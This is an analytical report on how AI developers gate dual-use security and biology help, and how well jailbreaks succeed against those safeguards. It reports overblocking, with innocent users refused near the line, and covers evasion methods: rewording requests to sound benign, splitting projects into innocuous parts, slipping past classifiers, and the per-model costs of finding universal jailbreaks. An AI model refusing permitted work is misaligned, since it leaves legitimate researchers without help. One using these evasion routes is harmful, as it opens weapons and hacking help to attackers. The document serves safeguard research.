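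OpenAI has since extended access to more vetted users. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, for selected Daybreak Red customers. It plans to offer the model to all approved Red customers, who can already use the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

Anthropic has also changed its system. Its earlier rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, divided blocked work into two categories. "Prohibited use", such as developing ransomware, had almost no legitimate purpose and stayed blocked even for verified users. "High risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities, was open to approved defenders. In October the company replaced this single level of approval with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

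| Group | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Secure code review, but no exploit creation with GPT-6 Astra | Code review, repairs, and finding flaws in one's own code |
| Vetted defenders | Daybreak Blue, for work such as malware analysis and incident response | Defense Access, for similar work, open to individuals |
| Vetted offensive testers | Daybreak Red, for exploit development and security testing | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users |
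| Narrowest group | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with GPT-6 Cyber | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users |

Anthropic's list of requests forbidden to everyone, at all three tiers, includes help with mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also includes any request with a stated malicious purpose, though an attacker can easily leave the purpose out. Irregular's framework would give a request the same ratings whether or not the purpose was stated.

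The two companies may also disagree about whom to trust. According to its eligibility guidance, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, although government red teams (teams that test defences by attacking them) can apply. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company supplies NATO's communications agency and several national cyber agencies. Companies that agree on which tasks need vetting could still give different people access to help with those tasks.

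### How security differs from biology

Irregular considers dual use a problem in both biology and security, but especially common in security. It gives no count of requests for either field, so this is an expert judgement. The access programmes support this judgement, because much of what the public models refuse in security is routine work for penetration testers.

Security also has agreed prohibitions, though requests that violate them can be much harder to recognise than a request for nerve-agent instructions. Linder and colleagues place one example request in their most severe category because it could cost lives. Most of it reads like routine maintenance of a hospital's backup power, but one added condition makes it dangerous.

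Victims can often undo at least part of the harm from a cyberattack by restoring files from backups, changing stolen passwords and fixing the flaw the attacker used. Linder and colleagues include reversibility in their risk scale. At the lowest level, victims can recover fully with little effort, while at the medium level, even partial recovery can take months. At the highest level, the damage is largely permanent and may include deaths. Most cyberattacks do far less harm than that, but a small share causes a disproportionate part of the total, so an average would understate the danger.

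Biological weapons are at the severe end of the range of potential harms. Deaths in an epidemic can't be undone the way lost data can be restored from a backup, and a vaccine usually takes far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update. A failure rate that is too high for help with a pandemic pathogen might therefore be tolerable for common security requests.

The clearest difference between computer security and biology is that a computer system has an owner who can authorise an attack on it. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Nobody can authorise the release of a pathogen, because nobody has authority over everyone it might infect. A biology programme can check a scientist's identity, employer and laboratory, but these checks show only that the person is likely to use the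 answer responsibly.

Permission is still hard to check. A confirmation in an application doesn't prove that the owner approved a particular attack months later. Anthropic already has applicants run a command to show that they administer a cloud account, and developers could ask for similar technical proof of control over a target. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside the user's authorisation and has trained the model to stay within the limits of a test. In one evaluation, the model left a forbidden service alone in 99.93% of runs, even without extra safety instructions. That evaluation measured obedience to stated limits, so it doesn't show that the model would detect a user's lie about who owns the target.

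### When a vetted user would get the same answer

Suppose someone jailbreaks the public version of GPT-6 Astra and obtains a working exploit that a Daybreak Red customer could have requested openly. The request is in disputed territory, but the jailbreak is a robustness failure because OpenAI had already decided that the public should not get such help. Security jailbreaks could therefore occur mostly on disputed requests without supporting the claim that the dispute causes them to succeed.

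Someone who jailbreaks the public model may get the same exploit as an approved user, but has accepted none of the conditions attached to approved access. OpenAI verifies Daybreak users' identities, monitors their use and requires legal attestations. Anthropic normally retains the data of customers in its programme and can withdraw their access. If the person jailbreaking the model is a penetration tester with the system owner's permission, the jailbreak may do little harm beyond breaking the developer's rules, but a criminal could use the same exploit to break into a hospital.

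Some biology jailbreaks likewise obtain information, such as virology, that Anthropic might have given a verified scientist. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't extend to biology, since Anthropic leaves its biology safeguards unchanged in every cyber tier. The virology answer is also harder to judge than security help, because no system owner can approve its use and the worst outcome is much harder to reverse.

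A jailbreak that obtains instructions for making and using a biological weapon is different, because even a vetted member of the public could not have received them. The closest equivalent in security is help that every tier forbids, such as help destroying data on a mass scale. Researchers comparing jailbreak rates across the two fields would therefore need to separate answers that a developer gives to some vetted users from those it gives to none.

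## Whether the text of a request can settle if it should be answered

Vetting users makes sense only if the text of a request can leave out something that matters to whether it should be answered. Wybitul argues that it often does. If he is right, a system that has only the text to go on will make some mistakes on requests near the disputed line, however carefully its developer writes the rules.

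### Two people who send the same words

Suppose a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack send a chatbot identically worded questions about viral surface proteins. A safeguard that reads only the text has no basis for treating them differently, so it must either help the attacker or refuse the researcher. Deciding at random would not help, because both senders would have the same chance of getting an answer.

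The researcher could explain why they are asking, but the attacker could copy the explanation. *Open Problems with Claude's Constitution*, an essay on the document that sets out Claude's values, discusses a similar case, in which a user claims to be a nurse. The essay argues that people find and share whatever claims work, so a developer needs a rule that still works when users largely know it. In the long run, that means trusting the claim only when it comes with signals that are hard to fake.

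The essay accepts a long, credible chat history as evidence that a user is a nurse. Wybitul is stricter, because users can make up their side of the chat history too. The effort of faking a long history may deter a casual liar, but probably not someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

Wybitul finds the same gap in three existing types of safeguard. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, takes it away from researchers and attackers alike. Safety training teaches a model to respond to context, but the context comes from the user. Classifiers also rely mostly on what users write, though Wybitul thinks developers could adapt them to use outside information.

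### Detect, verify, decide

Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone questions by default and letting users unlock them by proving who they are. Before launch, the developer and experts in the field sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and choose a check for each. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

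The system then handles each request in three steps:

1. As the model produces an answer, the system checks whether the answer falls into a restricted category.
2. If it does, the system looks up whether the user has the credential for that category.
3. The system lets the answer through, or refuses and tells the user which check would unlock it. If it is unsure about the category, it can allow the answer but log it for closer review.

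Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs less than $2 per user. The check is mainly useful for deterring people who fear being traced and for leaving investigators a record. A biosafety certificate is stronger evidence, because it shows that the holder can handle dangerous material responsibly. Neither reveals why someone is asking a particular question. The system uses credentials as a proxy for purpose, which works only to the extent that credentials predict purpose.

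If a model already refuses a question, verification can only help legitimate users, by giving them a way to get the answer. Wybitul thinks this need not reduce safety, as long as the checks deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. If the model currently answers the question, verification means that everyone who wants to keep asking must go through a check.

His estimate that requiring verification for all pathogen questions would affect 0.85% of queries concerns this second drawback. The estimate comes from a keyword search of the topic labels on a million conversations in the free and Pro versions of Claude. A similar search for biology of any kind found 2.98%. The data exclude business customers and software that connects to Claude directly, where professional biologists may be more common.

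### Whether resistance to jailbreaks is a separate problem

Wybitul calls resistance to jailbreaks "orthogonal" to the dual-use dilemma. He is right about the dilemma itself, because making a model impossible to jailbreak would not reveal who had sent the question about viral proteins.

Wybitul's remedy, however, depends on resistance to jailbreaks. The system checks credentials only after it recognises an answer as restricted, so an attack that hides the content from the classifier also avoids the credential check. He acknowledges that developers sometimes save time by using classifiers less capable than the main model, and that attackers can exploit the difference. He suggests storing each category of knowledge in a separate module within the model. An attacker who avoided detection by keeping a module from activating would then also lose access to the knowledge in it. The design is still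 purely theoretical.

The two problems also overlap because someone can split a forbidden project into several requests that each look permissible. Default refusal makes this harder, since the attacker needs a credential for every part the developer has classed as sensitive. But Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may break down into parts that harmless work also needs.

### How overlap weakens a classifier

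Most attackers and researchers will not send identical text, so a classifier usually has some differences to use. How well it can separate the two groups depends heavily on how much their requests overlap. Suppose a classifier scores requests by how dangerous they look, and benign requests average 0 while harmful ones average 2. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of each group lie within one point of its average.

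A developer willing to block 1% of benign requests has to set the threshold at about 2.33, which catches only 37% of harmful requests. If harmful requests scored 4 on average, the same threshold would catch 95% of them.

| Average score of harmful requests | Share caught at a threshold that blocks 1% of benign requests | Share caught at that threshold after rewording lowers harmful scores by 1 | Benign requests lost at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones |
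|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as benign) | 1% | Under 0.1% | 95% |
| 2 (much overlap) | 37% | 9% | 36% |
| 4 (little overlap) | 95% | 75% | 0.9% |

The top row corresponds to Wybitul's two senders. When harmful and benign requests look the same, the classifier does no better than chance. In the middle row, it misses 63% of harmful requests even without an attack.

Overlap also makes attacks more effective. Rewording that lowers every harmful request's score by one point cuts detection by about three-quarters in the middle row, but only by about a fifth in the bottom row. Jailbreaks could therefore succeed most often near the line even if experts agreed exactly where it was.

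On the mixed view, this is how an unsettled margin makes the agreed core harder to defend. If core requests normally score 4 and an attacker's disguise takes two points off, the disguised requests score like marginal ones, and 63% of them get through. The developer could lower the threshold to catch 95% of them, but that would block 36% of benign requests. Anthropic accepted this kind of overblocking when it launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology. If few legitimate users asked questions near the line, a developer could set a much lower threshold and still block few benign requests.

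Harmful requests are presumably rare, so even more of the refusals go to innocent users. If 100 out of 100,000 marginal requests are harmful, the original threshold blocks 37 harmful requests and 999 benign ones. Nearly everyone refused is then innocent, so the developer can't sensibly treat a refusal as proof of bad intent.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, and attackers can adapt to a threshold in ways that a fixed average doesn't capture. The example shows only how quickly detection falls as the two groups' scores move closer together.

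### Why the argument does not reach the core

The same-words argument requires at least one sender who should get the answer, and there is no such sender for requests that fall under the agreed prohibitions. If a researcher and an attacker both ask a public chatbot for complete nerve-agent instructions, a refusal wrongs neither of them. Wybitul accepts this, limiting his argument to the grey zone and granting that some requests are clearly harmful.

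For core requests, the text settles whether the model should answer, and a developer can't blame a harmful answer on missing context. The universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found worked on requests that the models had refused as harmful when asked without a jailbreak. Knowing more about the sender would not have changed whether the models should answer.

The core may still be a small part of what people ask. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, states that most high-risk biology queries are dual-use, but it doesn't give a count. Even if that is right, the core may account for a larger share of the danger than of the requests, because one complete set of instructions could do more harm than thousands of answers about viral proteins.

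### Disagreement, missing information or a poor classifier

Borderline requests can be hard to sort into harmful and benign for three reasons, which call for different remedies. First, people may disagree about values, and would still disagree if they knew exactly who sent the request. For example, they may dispute whether a vetted laboratory should get help making a virus better at evading immunity. Second, information may be missing, as with the question about viral proteins, where people would agree if they knew the sender. Third, the classifier may miss a difference that any expert would see in the text. A better classifier can fix only this third problem.

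A developer may have a clear rule, such as helping vaccine researchers and refusing attackers, but no way to tell which of them sent a request. If an attacker poses as a researcher and gets an answer, the failure doesn't fit neatly into either category used in the debate over jailbreaks, disputed lines and broken safeguards. The line was in the right place, and no safeguard broke down under attack. The developer could only choose whether to answer everyone who sent the request or no one. That choice is a form of line-drawing, but further debate among virologists would not remove the errors it causes.

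Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, provide evidence that poor classification plays a part. With the help of language models, they wrote 115 sets of requests on subjects from hazardous substances to fraud. Each set has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, with five wordings of the ambiguous one. They tested 20 language models and had one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade all the answers.

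On average, a model's answers were safe for all five wordings in 53% of the sets and unsafe for all five in 21%. In the remaining 25%, some answers were safe and others unsafe. Neither disagreement about values nor missing information explains these reversals well, because the wordings mean the same thing and reveal equally little about the sender. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar case in which OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered one wording in full detail and refused another that asked for exactly the same information.

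The 25% probably overstates how much depends on wording. Uppaal and colleagues ran many of the models at settings that let answers vary by chance, so some models might have given both safe and unsafe answers to the same wording. The grading model was also least reliable on ambiguous requests, where its harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with about 0.2 for benign and malicious requests.

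Uppaal and colleagues also checked whether models had detected the risk. When a model had answered an ambiguous request unsafely, they showed it the request again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests that they hadn't detected the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal. Better information about users would not directly prevent such unsafe answers, since the model could already determine from the text that it should hold back.

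The test can't measure how much harm comes from missing information. Uppaal and colleagues stated the malicious intent in the malicious versions, but a real attacker who wanted an answer would leave it out and send the ambiguous version.

In biology, the missing information is sometimes about the molecule rather than the user. In *Know Your Scientist*, a paper on AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that nobody can yet reliably predict from a design whether it will be toxic or cause disease. Comparing a design with known pathogens can catch a copy but will miss something truly new. Even a perfect record of who requested the design would not fill this gap, though investigators could use it to identify whom to question.

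### Judging the answer instead of the question

OpenAI's method, which Yuan and colleagues call safe completion, focuses less on what the user intends and more on what the answer contains. The model can answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or decline and suggest a safer alternative. During training, each answer is scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little.

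Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, trained this way, with o3, which OpenAI had trained to either comply or refuse. In a set of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5's answers to the dual-use prompts were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points. GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so the improvement can't all be credited to the training method.

To isolate the effect of the new training, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models and tested them on 620 prompts related to biological risk. The two were about equally safe, but the model with the new training scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The clearest safety gain in biology comes from a less controlled comparison between GPT-5 and o3. Graders rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers and 42.7% of o3's.

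Safe completion partly solves the problem that people with different purposes can send the same request. If a general explanation satisfies a student and is of little use to an attacker, the model can give it to both. But a vaccine researcher who needs the details still doesn't get them, and an attacker may find a general explanation useful.

In Uppaal and colleagues' study, the grading model judged 58% of general answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Models may choose general answers when a request is especially risky, so the similar figures for general and direct answers don't prove that leaving out detail is useless. But the figures do suggest that a model can reveal a dangerous mechanism or weak point without giving instructions.

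### What verification adds and where it can fail

Checking the user provides information that a system can't get from the text, however well it reads it. In the illustrative example with much overlap, suppose identity checks produce a second score that separates legitimate from malicious users as well as the text does, and that the two scores' errors are independent. A system that adds the scores and still blocks 1% of benign requests would catch 69% of harmful ones, up from 37% with the text score alone.

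Trusting credentials helps catch most attackers, but makes it harder to catch those who can obtain or fake credentials that look as good as a real scientist's. The combined system would catch such an attacker only 18% of the time, compared with 37% using the text alone.

Stolen credentials are one way to do this. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders an advantage, would filter dual-use security requests for most users but allow them for authorised researchers. It would add authentication and more logging and monitoring, partly to detect credential theft. Feldman and colleagues would also check users' activity against the work they have declared. In their example, someone developing flu vaccines could generate sequences resembling viral proteins, but the same output from someone who had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes would prompt a review. This kind of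 monitoring should expose a careless thief, but a careful one could avoid detection by keeping to the account holder's usual subjects.

Malicious insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. Feldman and colleagues propose that universities, companies and other research institutions vouch for their scientists. An institution that vouched carelessly would risk losing access for everyone there. AI providers would also share lists of users whose access they had withdrawn. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access system fully solves the insider problem and that a state could set up a front institution. They expect verification to work best against people acting alone, which would cover many of the novices who worry developers but fewer of the state programmes that Anthropic also cites.

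Checks on legitimacy also tend to favour people who already have recognised positions. This was a central concern among the experts interviewed for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Relying on the usual evidence, such as an institutional email address or a list of publications, disadvantages newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. Participants at a March workshop in Nairobi, held by the vaccine funder CEPI and the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa, wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local circumstances and come under representative, transparent oversight.

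Students and independent researchers face a similar difficulty. OpenAI's biology tier is for vetted organisations, which must describe themselves and their intended uses, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. A separate programme serves selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

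Feldman and colleagues suggest that institutions could sponsor outsiders and take responsibility for them, and add that a refusal to sponsor someone is itself a sign of risk. This seems unfair to people who have no contacts at an institution, since they would look the same as people whom institutions rejected for good reason.

Carter and Butchello prefer flexible criteria and would accept a reasonable explanation from someone who lacks the usual evidence. One of their interviewees wanted people rather than automated checks to assess applications. Wybitul likewise proposes manual approval for researchers in countries that don't issue the relevant certificates. Each of these exceptions gives an impostor another way to deceive reviewers, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that human review can become perfunctory.

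Carter and Butchello also recommend matching the checks to the risk. Their framework has four levels, and only tools at the lowest level should be available for anyone to download in full. They would apply the next lower level's checks if the developer keeps a tool on its own servers and oversees its use. A student could then use a low-risk tool online without any check, but a high-risk one would require proof of identity, a link to the scientific community and a reason for access.

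Linking names to questions also threatens privacy. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear policies and logging methods that protect users' identities. *KYR-Bio*, a hackathon prototype, would give researchers a portable credential that several providers could check without each receiving the person's file, so fewer companies would hold sensitive documents. But a provider that monitors accounts for misuse still needs a record of what each user asked.

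The broadest objection is that users can avoid all these checks by choosing another model. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls fail once models become widely available, because people can run open-weight models on their own computers and closed models can leak or be copied. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme can't work for open models, and conclude that developers should not openly release the biological tools it covers. For a chatbot developer, verification is therefore useful only to the extent that the developer's model is more capable than the best model people can use without a check.

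## Jailbreak tests on ambiguous and on clearly harmful requests

If jailbreaks succeed mainly on disputed requests, attacks should do worse on a test set that leaves those requests out. Hollinsworth and colleagues built such a set, ClearHarm, in June 2025, and their observations with it are the best evidence for the thesis.

### Why attacks look stronger on older test sets

ClearHarm is a response to older collections of harmful requests such as StrongREJECT, Do-Not-Answer and SORRY-Bench. Hollinsworth and colleagues object that some companies' rules allow many of the requests in existing sets. Several sets treat medical advice or arguments for extreme political opinions as harmful. Others include graphic violence and sexual content, on which developers can legitimately set different rules.

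Their other objection concerns dual-use requests. Their example is the second request in StrongREJECT, for step-by-step help with a bot that automates hate speech on social media. Without the word "hate", this becomes a request for an ordinary social media bot, which any developer would allow, and ChatGPT answered that version in detail. The answer would still help someone spread hate speech, because the same program can post any text.

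A researcher who scores that answer against the original request may record a successful jailbreak. Attacks that reword requests heavily can therefore look very effective, even if much of their success comes from replacing a forbidden request with a permitted one. In the bot example, no safeguard has failed, because the developer wants the model to help people program bots.

To avoid both problems, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest categories of request that a model should refuse. They chose biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons (malicious code). In the same conversation, they asked for examples that were strictly harmful rather than dual-use, with a similar mix of grammatical forms in every category. This gave them 179 "single-use" requests, which they consider enough for testing models but too few for training them.

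The post announcing ClearHarm reports that, in internal tests, many jailbreaks that had looked very effective on older sets were significantly less helpful for obtaining what is requested in ClearHarm. This is what we would expect if jailbreaks succeed mainly where the line is disputed, but the post gives no success rates and leaves the results to a later paper. A typical attack's success rate might have fallen from 90% to 70% or from 90% to 5%, and only the larger kind of drop would support the claim that jailbreaks seldom work on agreed prohibitions.

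ClearHarm's requests are less ambiguous than those in older sets, but they also concern more dangerous subjects, which developers have stronger reasons to guard against. A request for a threatening message to a former partner is clearly harmful too, yet a developer has much less reason to build a special classifier for it. If jailbreaks worked well for such messages and badly for weapons requests, stronger defences would explain the difference better than a clearer line.

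The way the researchers obtained the requests may also have contributed. When a model proposes requests that ought to be refused, it will probably produce ones that it recognises easily, and other models may recognise them just as easily. The post describes no review by weapons experts. Some of the 179 requests may therefore be easy to refuse because they sound alarming, regardless of how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

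### When a request no longer sounds harmful

How often models give harmful help on older test sets depends heavily on how alarming the requests sound. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that models gave harmful help with about 4% of StrongREJECT's requests as written, and with 88% once the requests no longer sounded harmful.

Supporters of the line-drawing view can compare these results to the bot example. Perhaps a model should answer a request that no longer sounds harmful. If so, the high success rate would show that many of the original requests were ordinary ones with a malicious purpose attached.

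Supporters of the rival view can point out that Golchin and Wetter tried to preserve the malicious aim and every relevant detail, and counted an answer only if it was both unsafe and practical. On this reading, the developer's rule still covered the request, and the model failed to detect it because it had learned to react to vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data-labelling company Labelbox, interpret their results this way. They argue that even attackers with little skill rarely use openly incriminating language, so low success rates on the older sets made models look safer than they were.

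Each side may be right about some of the requests. To tell which, a researcher would need to ask experts whether a model that saw only the reworded request should refuse it. An average success rate doesn't show this. A cleaner test would use requests for information that is dangerous no matter how someone asks for it.

### How FAR.AI chose clearly harmful requests

FAR.AI tried to write such requests for its AI Security Leaderboard, which it launched in July 2026. Timm and colleagues used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the requests in each domain came from a set called DeepHarm and half from a set called Propensity.

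DeepHarm consists of the 180 technical requests that outside experts reviewed. The researchers divided each domain into six subjects and used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to draft 15 requests on each. They then had it remove dual-use framing, filler and any statement of the user's purpose. Commercial models often refused to rate the drafts, so the researchers used three other open-weight models. They then selected six requests per subject for the experts to review.

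They looked for requests that were very likely to serve a malicious purpose rather than the most destructive ones. Safeguards may recognise extreme requests more easily, so a test made up of them could miss weaknesses in other areas where attackers want help.

The two experts assessed whether each DeepHarm request made scientific sense, whether someone could reword it in benign terms, and whether its harm went beyond dual use. To meet the harm criterion, a request had to have little or no legitimate academic or industrial use.

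The criterion about rewording excludes requests like the one for a hate-speech bot. Timm and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to get a gun to shoot into a crowd. This request does not qualify because, without the stated purpose, it is an ordinary question about getting a gun. The researchers do not mention having the revised requests rated again.

Propensity's 180 requests are less technical and make their harmful purpose clear. The researchers took many of them from an earlier FAR.AI collection and had language models write the rest. No subject experts reviewed the requests.

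A universal jailbreak must work on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests, which is 54, so the results can't easily be explained by a few ambiguous requests. Each domain has 36 Propensity requests and 36 DeepHarm requests, so the attack must work on at least 18 from each set. Attributing a universal chemistry jailbreak entirely to an unclear line would therefore require arguing that the line was unclear for at least 54 requests, including at least 18 whose harmful purpose is plain.

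### What the models did without an attack

Timm and colleagues also sent every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak, to imitate a user who keeps asking. They counted the model as complying if any of the ten answers gave real help. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15. All 17 cases came from DeepHarm.

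Grok's lapses did not cluster in the fields where experts disagreed most. Seven involved radiological and nuclear threats, four involved explosives, three cyber, one biology and none chemistry. Chemistry and explosives together made up 40% of the requests but only 27% of Grok's lapses, though 15 cases are too few to show much of a pattern.

The researchers then asked each model whether a responsible assistant should refuse each request. The models classified the requests as harmful in 1,439 of 1,440 cases. The exception was Grok's rating of one explosives request.

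This near-perfect result is partly due to how the researchers counted. If a system blocked the classification question or the model declined to answer it, they counted that as recognising the request as harmful. Fable 5's system had blocked every request in the ten-run test before the model generated anything, so its perfect score may come from its filters alone.

Gemini's results are better evidence. In the ten-run test, its system blocked no requests about explosives, cyber threats, or radiological and nuclear threats before the model could respond, so the model itself probably classified most of these requests as harmful. It also refused nearly all of them.

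Suppose a model classifies a request as one to refuse, declines it ten times in a row, and then answers it under attack. Disagreement about where the line falls is a poor explanation for that answer, even if the attack works by making the model misread the request.

### How many attacks worked

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, most of which they adapted from published research, code repositories and online communities. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the 1,000 random attacks and the experienced tester's 500 covered only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

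To save money, the researchers dropped weak attacks early. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 different requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they tried the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the domain, where an attack had to succeed on at least 75%.

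| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the tester's 500 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The results for Grok and Gemini therefore contradict the claim that jailbreaks rarely succeed on agreed prohibitions. The tester had not tailored the random attacks to any particular model or domain, and most fell short of the threshold. But an attacker needs only one that works, and someone with experience would find one quickly.

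Many of the tester's attacks worked in three or more domains. A dispute among chemists can't easily explain why an attack also works on nuclear and cyber requests. Such an attack more likely weakens something the domains share, such as the model's general tendency to refuse.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are reassuring only about this kind of attack. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that the true share of working attacks is below about 0.3%. But with more than 100 million possible combinations, even a share of one in 10,000 would mean more than 10,000 universal jailbreaks.

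*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others. If so, the two strong results protect the public less than they seem to, as long as a model with weaker safeguards has similar capabilities. The models with the weakest safeguards matter most for judging whether attackers can get forbidden help from some leading model, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about whether clear prohibitions are technically enforceable.

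### Comparing costs across the five domains

Experts disagreed more about chemistry and explosives than about the other domains, so if unclear lines help attackers, universal jailbreaks should be easier to find in those two. The leaderboard offers a rough test of this.

Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a reliable attack for someone who has their toolkit and tries random attacks one at a time. This attacker tests each attack on eight requests, discards it if it works on fewer than four, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is reliable. The expected cost is roughly the price of one attempt, multiplied by the average number of attempts per attack and by the number of attacks tried before one is confirmed. They raise the estimate when the successful attacks are close copies of each other, because these represent fewer separate weaknesses.

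Suppose that one attack in ten passes the short test and one in a hundred is universal. The attacker makes eight attempts with every attack and another 95 with each one that passes, an average of 17.5 attempts per attack. Trying about 100 attacks would take about 1,750 attempts. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per attempt, the search would cost about $175.

The table compares the researchers' estimates with the experts' agreement and with the share of requests each system blocked before the model generated an answer. The blocking figures come from the test without jailbreaks and are averages across the two sets of requests.

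| Domain | Agreement between experts | Cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cost for Grok 4.5 | Blocked by Gemini's system | Blocked by Grok's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Lower | $307 | $102 | 1% | 39% |
| Explosives | Lower | $316 | $164 | 0% | 0% |
| Radiological and nuclear | High | $393 | $136 | 0% | 6% |
| Cyber | High | $581 | $206 | 0% | 0% |
| Biology | High | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | 99% | 82% |

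Gemini's jailbreak costs follow the order the thesis predicts, with the lowest costs in the two less settled fields. If cost were unrelated to expert agreement, those two fields would still have the lowest costs one time in ten. Grok's costs fit the thesis less well, because radiological and nuclear jailbreaks cost less than explosives jailbreaks. An order at least as favourable to the thesis as Grok's would arise by chance one time in five. Grok's result also doesn't independently confirm Gemini's, since both models faced the same attacks and requests.

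The order of the categories by cost also depends on how the attacker searches. Timm and colleagues repeated the estimate for an attacker who skips the short test and runs every attack on the full 103 requests. For Gemini, the estimated cost is then $1,900 for explosives, $2,800 for radiological and nuclear, $3,300 for chemistry and $6,200 for cyber, so chemistry goes from cheapest to third cheapest. Grok's order stays the same.

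A third way of calculating cost partly reverses the order of Grok's domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber Grok's weakest domain and puts the cost of a jailbreak there at $24, while the technical report estimates $206. The lower figure probably comes from dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, without adjusting for reliability and near-copies. By that measure, cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak, even though the experts largely agreed about it.

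The differences between domains probably do not come mainly from random variation in the choice of attacks. The random attacks and the tester's attacks tended to succeed most in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of a model (Gemini or Grok) with a domain.

But the cost differences that might reflect unclear lines are small. Excluding biology, the most expensive domain costs about twice as much as the cheapest for both Gemini and Grok. The differences between companies are far larger. On the same chemistry requests, the estimated cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is over $14,200, at least 46 times the figure for Gemini and 139 times that for Grok. Model prices differ, which affects these ratios, but this can't explain why hundreds of attacks worked on Gemini and Grok and none worked on the other models.

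This comparison may underestimate how much ambiguity helps an attacker. The experts only partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, and in most cases both rated a request's scientific sense and its focus on misuse as at least medium. The leaderboard therefore compares clearly prohibited requests with somewhat less clearly prohibited ones. It contains few, if any, of the ordinary research questions that make up most of the disputed cases, where attacks might work much more often or be unnecessary.

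A sharper test would compare requests within one domain, so that the same defences protected all of them. Researchers could check whether an attack on chemistry requests works more often when the two experts disagreed about the request than when they agreed. FAR.AI collected the ratings and outcomes for individual requests that this comparison would need, but it reports the results by domain.

### Why biology was harder to jailbreak

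The gap between biology and the other domains is much larger than any difference between fields with lower and higher agreement. Experts also agreed about cyber and about radiological and nuclear threats, yet universal jailbreaks of Gemini and Grok in those domains cost a few hundred dollars or less. This weakens the argument, which supporters of the thesis could make, that the clearest prohibition is also the best protected.

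The companies defend biology more heavily than those domains. Gemini's system blocked almost every biology request before the model generated an answer, but blocked almost nothing in the other four domains. Google therefore appears to have placed a filter in front of Gemini that covers biology and little else in this test. Grok's system blocked 82% of biology requests and no cyber requests.

Test results for successive versions of Grok also suggest that engineering matters. The tester found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the number in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Biologists did not settle a dispute in the time between the two releases, so a change in the safeguards or the model more plausibly explains the drop in biology.

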